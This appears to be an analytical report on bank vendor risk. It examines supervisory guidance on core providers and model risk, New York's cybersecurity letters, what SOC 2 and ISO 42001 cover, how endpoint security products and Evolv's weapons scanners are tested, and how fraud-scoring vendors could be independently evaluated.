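The American Bankers Association has asked regulators to examine more kinds of vendors and to be more open about the performance of core providers, which supply the software in which banks keep their accounts, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Core providers are the only group of bank vendors with a good public measure of concentration. The OCC (2025) cites a survey in which the three largest served more than 70% of US depository institutions in 2022, and the largest served 42%.

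Core providers often sell fraud and security tools alongside the core software, so some small banks' fraud checks probably depend on these same companies. The survey doesn't measure how many banks this affects.

The agencies issued their third-party proposal and a statement on supervising core providers on the same day. Campbell (2026) reported in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that the agencies believe core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the checks banks are supposed to make. If a bank with a long-standing contract can't get answers from its core provider, it will probably have the same trouble with a fraud vendor bundled with that provider.

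### The new guidance on model risk

The closest thing in US supervision to a check on fraud-scoring accuracy is guidance on model risk, the harm a bank can suffer by relying on a wrong or misused model. The main text from April 2011 was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the new version that replaced it on 17 April 2026.

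The new text says a good deal about vendor models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledges that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methods, but it still counts validating the product as an important part of managing its risk. A bank, or an outside expert working for it, should:

1. understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance;
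2. compare the model's outputs with what really happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis;
3. keep monitoring the model to see whether it still suits the bank's use;
4. document and justify any changes it makes to fit the model to its own business.

Outcomes analysis is the step most likely to reveal a blind spot. A bank can do it without the vendor's permission or source code, by comparing the fraud scores it received with the frauds its customers later reported.

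SR 11-7 advised banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable. The new section on vendors omits this advice. The 2023 third-party guidance covers contingency plans in general, but the agencies are proposing to replace that too.

The new guidance also leaves out many of the products that banks use for fraud and security:

| Product | Does the guidance apply? |
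|---|---|
| Machine-learning fraud score at a bank with $100 billion in assets | Yes |
| The same score at a bank with $2 billion in assets | Usually not |
| Fraud rules that investigators wrote by hand | No |
| Language model that sorts security alerts | No |

The second row follows from a size threshold. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with unusually complex models may also need it. The third row follows from the definition of a model, which excludes fixed rules that have no basis in statistical theory. Such rules can still do a lot of harm when nobody measures their false alarms, as happened with California's unemployment screen.

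The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". This is partly reasonable, since an examiner can't validate a language model's design with the methods that suit a conventional fraud model, and a detailed rule written in April 2026 might already be out of date. But the agencies could have kept outcomes analysis, because a bank that uses a language model to close 95% of its alerts can still have analysts review a sample of the closed ones.

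A bank's general risk management still applies to tools outside the guidance. In April, the OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it would issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI. No title in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) up to 2 December mentions such a request.

Even where the guidance applies, a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe, but by then the losses may already have occurred.

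### New York asks about single points of failure

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises state-chartered banks, insurers and other financial companies. Unlike the federal guidance, its cybersecurity regulation is binding. Firms must assess their risks at least once a year, keep a policy on vendor security and certify each year whether they complied. The department explains in letters what it expects.

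The letter of 21 October 2025 on vendors adds no new requirements, according to Law360's *NY Banking Brief*, but it makes it harder for a firm to claim that it did not understand the regulation. American Banker's *New York says banks are responsible for vendors' cyber risk* reports that a firm should have its vendors demonstrate their security through outside audits or recognised frameworks, and should verify that the vendors test their incident plans.

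The letter also covers contracts, and a summary in PYMNTS lists audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and information about subcontractors. If the vendor uses AI, the contract should state whether it may train models on the firm's data. That clause is difficult to negotiate with a vendor of pooled fraud scores, because a bank that refused to share its data would weaken the service for the other banks, and for itself if they did the same.

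On 21 May 2026, six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the department published two more letters. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* (2026), one lists measures for a period of heightened threat that would give attackers fewer ways in and help firms detect them sooner and recover better. The other, on frontier AI, refers firms' security chiefs to particular parts of that list and adds its own recommendations. Like most of the European warnings, the letters are mainly about attackers who use AI.

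The September 2026 guidance on risk assessments comes closer to addressing shared vendors. Pape's *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (2026) reports that the department wants firms to identify where several critical functions depend on one provider, which its earlier vendor guidance had not asked them to do. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* adds that the launch of a powerful new AI model can be a reason to update the assessment before the year is up.

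To answer the question properly, a bank has to map the suppliers behind its vendors, such as a cloud company that several vendors share. It can do this only if the vendors disclose those suppliers, and Pape (2026) reported in *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* that many banks can't say what software their IT provider runs.

The question is also limited to several functions at one firm, whereas common-cause failure often involves one function at many firms. If 200 New York banks all used the same fraud vendor only for fraud scoring, each could truthfully report that it had no such concentration. The department could find the pattern by collecting the maps and searching them for repeated names, but it does not appear to have announced a plan to do that.

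### What each supervisor can see

The four approaches give supervisors quite different information:

| Approach | Whom the supervisor questions | Can it count a vendor's customers? | What a customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Four cloud companies | More easily from March 2027, using firms' registers | Incident reports and some test results |
| US vendor examinations | Any vendor whose services fall under the Act | Yes, for vendors it examines | The report, if it was already a customer |
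| US bank supervision | The bank | Only by combining many banks' records | Little about the vendor |
| New York's regulation | The bank or insurer | Only by combining many firms' assessments | Little about the vendor |

The most useful power for a failure like the CrowdStrike update would be to ask the vendor how it releases changes. The UK has that power over four companies. US regulators may have it over hundreds, but the public can't tell how often they use it on security vendors.

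US supervisors could look for blind spots by comparing fraud losses across one vendor's customers, as EU supervisors could with DORA's registers. The US supervisors have access to the banks' records and, in some cases, to the vendor, but nothing suggests that they make this comparison.

### What a small bank can ask for

The right to audit a vendor is less common than readers of regulators' letters might expect. In a survey reported by Pape in August 2026, only 58% of community and midsize banks had that right over their IT provider. Many of those banks probably never use it, because a bank with 40 employees has nobody available to do an audit.

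Small banks also have little leverage. The OCC says their reduced negotiating power leads to burdensome contract terms and bundled products with higher fees. A bank's strongest threat is to leave, and PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) points out that vendor risk can become dependency when a bank lacks that leverage.

A small bank can probably get a standard security report, a list of the vendor's main subcontractors and a promise to report breaches. It might persuade the vendor to keep the bank's customer data for less time, perhaps for a fee. It is much less likely to get details of the model's training data, a visit to the vendor's offices or a guarantee about the share of frauds caught.

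It can still measure that share itself, but its own figures will be rough. If c is the share of frauds caught and n is the number of frauds in the sample, then

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(c × (1 − c) / n).

A small bank with eight card frauds a day, as in the earlier example, has about 240 a month. If its vendor catches 83% of them, the margin of error on that monthly rate is about five percentage points either way. If criminals invented a method that made up 2% of frauds and the vendor missed it completely, the bank's catch rate would fall by less than two points. The bank would see about five unusual cases a month, which it could easily put down to bad luck.

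If a hundred such banks pooled their results, they would have about 480 of those cases and a margin of only half a point, so they would very likely notice. This seems to be the best argument for the joint arrangements in the September proposal, as long as the members share results and not just questionnaires.

On a larger scale, the FDIC is planning an independent body that would help certify whether vendors meet federal guidelines on third-party risk, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Certification would save small banks much repeated work. But the guidelines are about managing risk, so unless the body adds a standard for accuracy, a certified vendor could still miss a lot of fraud.

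### What a SOC 2 report covers

The security report a small bank receives is usually a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a vendor's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, and the vendor chooses which of the others to include.

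A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The vendor writes the description of its system, and the auditor tests the controls and lists any exceptions.

For many controls, the auditor checks a sample. Suppose a vendor must get a second engineer to approve every update, but one update in 50 goes out without approval. If the auditor checks 25 updates at random, the chance of finding no violation is 0.98^25, or about 60%. A clean report is therefore good evidence against widespread carelessness but weaker evidence against occasional lapses.

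The larger limitation is that a control can work as described and still fail to prevent harm. An auditor who asked whether CrowdStrike had run its automated check on the July 2024 file would have found that it had. Similarly, if a vendor's policy lets it keep licence scans for a year, an auditor testing compliance with that policy won't object to a nine-month-old scan.

Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data as intended. Its criteria refer to complete and accurate processing, but they don't cover whether a fraud score is right. A model that receives every payment and returns every score on time could satisfy the auditor even if it rates a new kind of fraud as safe.

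### What an ISO 42001 certificate adds

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To earn a certificate, a vendor has to show an outside certifier that it assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and their effects on people, monitors them and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year, and may cover only some of the vendor's products.

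The certifier assesses the organisation's procedures and does not measure the model's accuracy. Two fraud vendors could both hold the certificate even if one caught 80% of frauds and the other 40%, as long as each set its own targets and followed its process. The certificate also does not protect against a government order. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, about seventeen months before it had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

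| A bank's question | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Did the vendor control access to customer data? | Yes, for the systems and months covered | Not directly |
| Did the vendor follow its own process for updates? | Yes, often from a sample | Partly, for AI systems in scope |
| Does the vendor assess how its AI could harm people? | No | Yes, as a procedure |
| How much fraud does the model miss? | No | No |
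| How many honest customers does it flag? | No | No |
| What happens if its AI developer withdraws a model? | Perhaps, if the report covers availability | Perhaps, if the vendor has planned for it |

The last three questions need other evidence, such as independent product tests, the bank's own results and an exercise in which the bank runs without the vendor for a day.

A bank can still learn a lot from a SOC 2 report if it reads past the auditor's opinion. The report should state which suppliers the audit left out, and a vendor that rents its cloud and its AI model may have excluded both. The report also lists the controls the customer has to operate, such as removing former employees' accounts, and a small bank may well have assigned nobody to operate them.

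## Tests of whether detection products work: MITRE's evaluations and Evolv's scanners

Certificates and audit reports cover how a vendor manages its work, not how many attacks its product misses. Independent testers publish figures on the attacks that endpoint sensors miss. Schools that bought weapons scanners from the US company Evolv had much less information about what the scanners missed, and there seems to be no public test of the fraud scores that banks buy.

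### How MITRE replays an attack

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions. Since 2019 it has also run a yearly test of security products, ATT&CK Evaluations: Enterprise. Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, describes the process, which works roughly like this:

1. MITRE's analysts choose real attack groups and break their past intrusions into separate actions.
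2. A second team rebuilds those actions as a complete intrusion into a simulated company's network.
3. MITRE runs the intrusion against the products of vendors that have volunteered.
4. For each small step, MITRE records whether the product detected it and how much the product explained.

According to Cynet, a vendor that takes part in MITRE's evaluations, a detection earns the best grade if it tells the analyst what the intruder did, why and how. A detection that explains only what and why earns a lower grade, and one that shows little more than that something suspicious happened earns the lowest. MITRE publishes the results but does not rank the products, so vendors rank them in their own marketing.

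### Nearly perfect scores in 2025

The latest published round, released on 10 December 2025 (MITRE, 2025), had 11 participants: Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure. MITRE modelled one intrusion on Scattered Spider, a criminal group that often tricks staff into giving it access, and the other on Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. The test included attacks in the cloud for the first time.

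CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection, 100% protection and no false alarms. Sophos said it had raised useful alerts for every step. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) puts the average detection rate at almost 100%, whereas in 2024 about two-thirds of participants had detected fewer than half the steps.

Some of that rise probably came from weaker vendors leaving. Suppose six products each detect 95% of steps and twelve each detect 40%, for an average of 58%. If eight of the weaker products drop out, the average rises to 73% without any product improving.

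MITRE tested for false alarms using harmless activities, which a good product should have left alone. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, from Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked something in this test. Cybereason still advertised "no false positives". The company may have been counting only the detection tests, but a hospital reading the advertisement would not know that.

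The number of alerts also varied widely. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful per intrusion, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. Many of those were low priority, and customers might never see them. In CISA's exercise at a government services body, real alerts went unanswered among thousands of false ones, so a product that detects every step of an intrusion can still leave its customer badly protected.

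MITRE dropped a planned test of changes to login systems because it could not reliably distinguish an attacker's actions from an administrator's. A product on a customer's network will have the same trouble, since MITRE had it even though it wrote the attack.

### Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdraw

Participation in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 19 in 2024, and three of the largest then stayed out of the 2025 round. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, said that Microsoft wanted to put all its resources into its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks gave similar reasons.

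Those reasons are plausible but incomplete. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that the test takes vendors a lot of work. He admitted that MITRE may have made it too hard and that its yearly forum for planning the test with vendors had lapsed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). MITRE had begun counting alerts in 2024, which made it riskier for vendors to try for a high score by flagging everything. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", although CrowdStrike took part that year and advertised its result.

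The three companies continued outside testing. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q4 2025 Endpoint Protection* (2025) lists Microsoft and SentinelOne among the vendors in a commercial laboratory's December 2025 test. But MITRE's latest results leave out Microsoft's sensor, one of the most widely shared products.

In February 2026, MITRE set up an advisory council to support the ATT&CK programme (MITRE, 2026). It promised a unified scoring system and "no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 evaluations (MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *RSAC Conference 2026*, 2026). Field Effect (2026), a smaller vendor, said in May that it was taking part. The results do not seem to be out yet, and there appears to be no public word that the three large vendors have returned.

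Some of them have joined a rival test called PIVOT, run by SE Labs, a commercial laboratory in London. Participants include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that results are due in January 2027, after analysts at Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence. SE Labs says it does not tell vendors when attacks will come and does not allow artificial settings. Both rules address complaints about MITRE's test.

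### Commercial laboratories

SE Labs also regularly publishes tests of endpoint products. For its *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026), it tested six products between April and June, each against 75 common threats and 25 targeted attacks. Products from Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Trellix stopped all 100, Sophos stopped 99 and Microsoft 98. None blocked any of the legitimate software, and all six won the top award.

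The overall rating shows little of the difference between the products, because 680 of the 1,080 available points are for leaving legitimate software and websites alone. Microsoft therefore scored 99% overall despite missing two of the 25 targeted attacks (8%).

Twenty-five attacks are also too few to separate good products from very good ones, and Microsoft's two misses could easily be bad luck. A product that missed 11% of such attacks in the long run would still stop all 25 about one time in 20 (0.89^25 ≈ 0.05).

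AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, names only the products that pass some of its tests:

| Test | What the tester measures | Latest result | Does the public see poor results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's evaluations | Detection of each step, plus blocking | Average detection near 100% among 11 vendors | Yes |
| SE Labs' endpoint test | Whole attacks stopped, and legitimate software allowed | 98 to 100 of 100 attacks stopped | Yes |
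| AV-Comparatives' detection test | Visibility of a 14-stage attack, and alerts on harmless activity | Nine products certified | No |
| PIVOT | Detection and blocking across whole attacks | Due in January 2027 | SE Labs has promised full results |

AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) explains that vendors who fail get private feedback. This encourages vendors to enter, but a bank can't tell whether a product missing from the results failed or never took the test. The laboratories also earn money from the industry they test. SE Labs, for instance, sells consultancy to vendors, which gives it a reason to keep them willing to come back, though that doesn't make its results wrong.

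### What a perfect score leaves open

MITRE announces the type of attacker beforehand, and Techzine compares the evaluation to an open-book exam. NetSPI's *Painting a Threat Detection Landscape* points out that a product can also detect the one version of a technique that MITRE used and miss others. SE Labs tests products with threats found on the internet and publicly available hacking tools. It doesn't write its own malware, so it sees "no technical reason why any vendor being tested should do poorly". These tests are good at exposing products that fail against known methods, but they provide much weaker evidence about how products handle new ones.

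AI may widen that gap. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. Unlike a replayed attack, which follows a script, a capable model can try something else when a product blocks it. Having such a model attack each vendor's product on a closed network would be a more demanding test.

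Settings matter just as much. SE Labs configured each product as its vendor recommended. Techzine reported that some vendors in MITRE's 2024 round chose settings that would have produced more alerts than a real security team could handle. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek said that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the test as a competition.

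Results from ordinary networks look far worse. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) draws on more than 338 million simulated attacks. Picus sells these simulations, so it benefits from alarming results. It also counts single actions by an intruder who is already inside, while SE Labs counts whole attacks, which a product can stop without blocking every action. Even so, the gap between 37% and 98% suggests that customers should test their own installations.

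A test result also goes out of date quickly. CrowdStrike's sensor went from version 7.35 to 7.39 during SE Labs' ten-week test, which began in April. Between versions, CrowdStrike also releases rule updates like the one that caused the July 2024 crash.

MITRE publishes results for each step, so a supervisor could check whether two vendors missed the same ones, which MITRE's summaries do not show. Commercial products tend to cover many of the same techniques and leave out the same difficult ones, so switching vendors may not remove a blind spot. The 2024 round is more useful for this check because it had plenty of misses to compare, while the 2025 round had hardly any.

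### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. Visitors pass between two pillars without emptying their bags, sensors measure how objects disturb a magnetic field, and software flags objects that look like weapons. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a complaint that more than 800 schools in 40 states used the scanners, and that schools made up about half of Evolv's business.

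The FTC accused Evolv of making claims it could not support. Evolv had told customers that its AI detected weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, and that the scanners were more accurate, faster and cheaper to run than metal detectors. According to the complaint, the scanners missed weapons at several schools and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had got past a scanner. The school raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

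At that rate, a school with 1,000 students would have to check 500 of them every morning. If each check took 30 seconds, four guards would need about an hour. The school would have to choose between missing knives and running a slow manual search, so it could not get what the advertising had promised.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement bars unsupported claims about accuracy, false alarms, speed, costs and the use of AI. Schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023 got 60 days to cancel contracts that usually ran for several years. Evolv paid no fine. It said the case concerned past marketing language and that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. That is a fair reading of the settlement, but the disputed marketing was about whether the scanners found weapons.

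Most of the eligible schools appear to have kept their scanners. Some may have been satisfied, while others may have been reluctant to remove a security measure with nothing to replace it.

Few test data are available. Researchers at the University of Southern Mississippi tested the scanner in 2021, and BBC News later reported from the unpublished results that it had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few attempts, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, but even the low end is far worse than advertised. In the summer of 2024, New York's police scanned 2,749 subway passengers. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms, so about nine in ten alarms were false. The police did not search everyone the scanners had cleared, so the trial could not measure how many weapons the scanners missed. No independent test from schools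 seems to have appeared since the settlement.

The alleged failure at Evolv, unlike those at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, was in detection itself, so AI is a more plausible cause, though the sensors may also have contributed. A state could fairly easily have tested one scanner with a few hundred walk-throughs at each sensitivity setting and given the results to every district. Instead, each district had to judge the vendor's claims mostly on its own.

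### No public test for fraud scores

Fraud scoring seems to have no equivalent of MITRE's evaluations, in which an independent body would test named vendors' products on the same payments and publish how much fraud each one missed. One of the most widely used public datasets contains 284,807 European card payments from two days in September 2013, 492 of them fraudulent. In 2022, researchers at Feedzai released a dataset of synthetic bank account applications. These datasets are useful for comparing algorithms, but they don't show how well a vendor's product works at a bank.

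Several obstacles explain the gap:

- Payment data are private. A tester can disguise names and account numbers, but removing too much detail also removes the patterns a fraud model needs.
- Much of a shared vendor's advantage comes from its history of each card and shop. A file of unfamiliar payments would take that advantage away.
- Criminals adapt. A detailed public list of the frauds each vendor missed would tell them which banks to try.
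- Confirmed answers arrive late, since a customer may take weeks to notice a fraud. If the bank blocked the payment, it may never learn whether the payment was genuine.

Endpoint testers avoid the last problem because they launch the attacks themselves and so know which events are attacks. Synthetic payments would give a supervisor the same advantage. The supervisor could compare vendors by reusing Project Hertha's design, including its unfamiliar types of crime. Each vendor would score the test payments one at a time and get its fraud reports weeks late, as happens in practice. The supervisor would publish the share of frauds each vendor found but keep details of the frauds it missed confidential.

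The supervisor could also measure how many days each vendor took to start catching a new type of fraud, since that delay largely determines the harm from a shared blind spot. It could also simulate enough frauds to measure catch rates precisely. If a vendor caught 80% of 2,000 simulated frauds of one type, the margin of error would be less than two percentage points, far smaller than a small bank could achieve using only the fraud cases it sees.

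A poor score would still be weak evidence against a vendor, because simulated customers may not behave like real ones. Vendors could also tune their products to the simulator, as some did to MITRE's test. Knowing which frauds every vendor missed would be more useful, since that would point to a weakness that switching vendors could not fix.

Real payments would make a better second stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests face recognition software that vendors submit, running it on images it keeps private and publishing the results by vendor name. A central bank could do the same with sealed payment records old enough for most frauds to have been discovered. This would work better for FICO, whose software banks can run themselves, than for Visa, whose score depends on its live network. A supervisor could instead ask Visa for the scores it gave at the time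 and compare them with the frauds that banks later confirmed.
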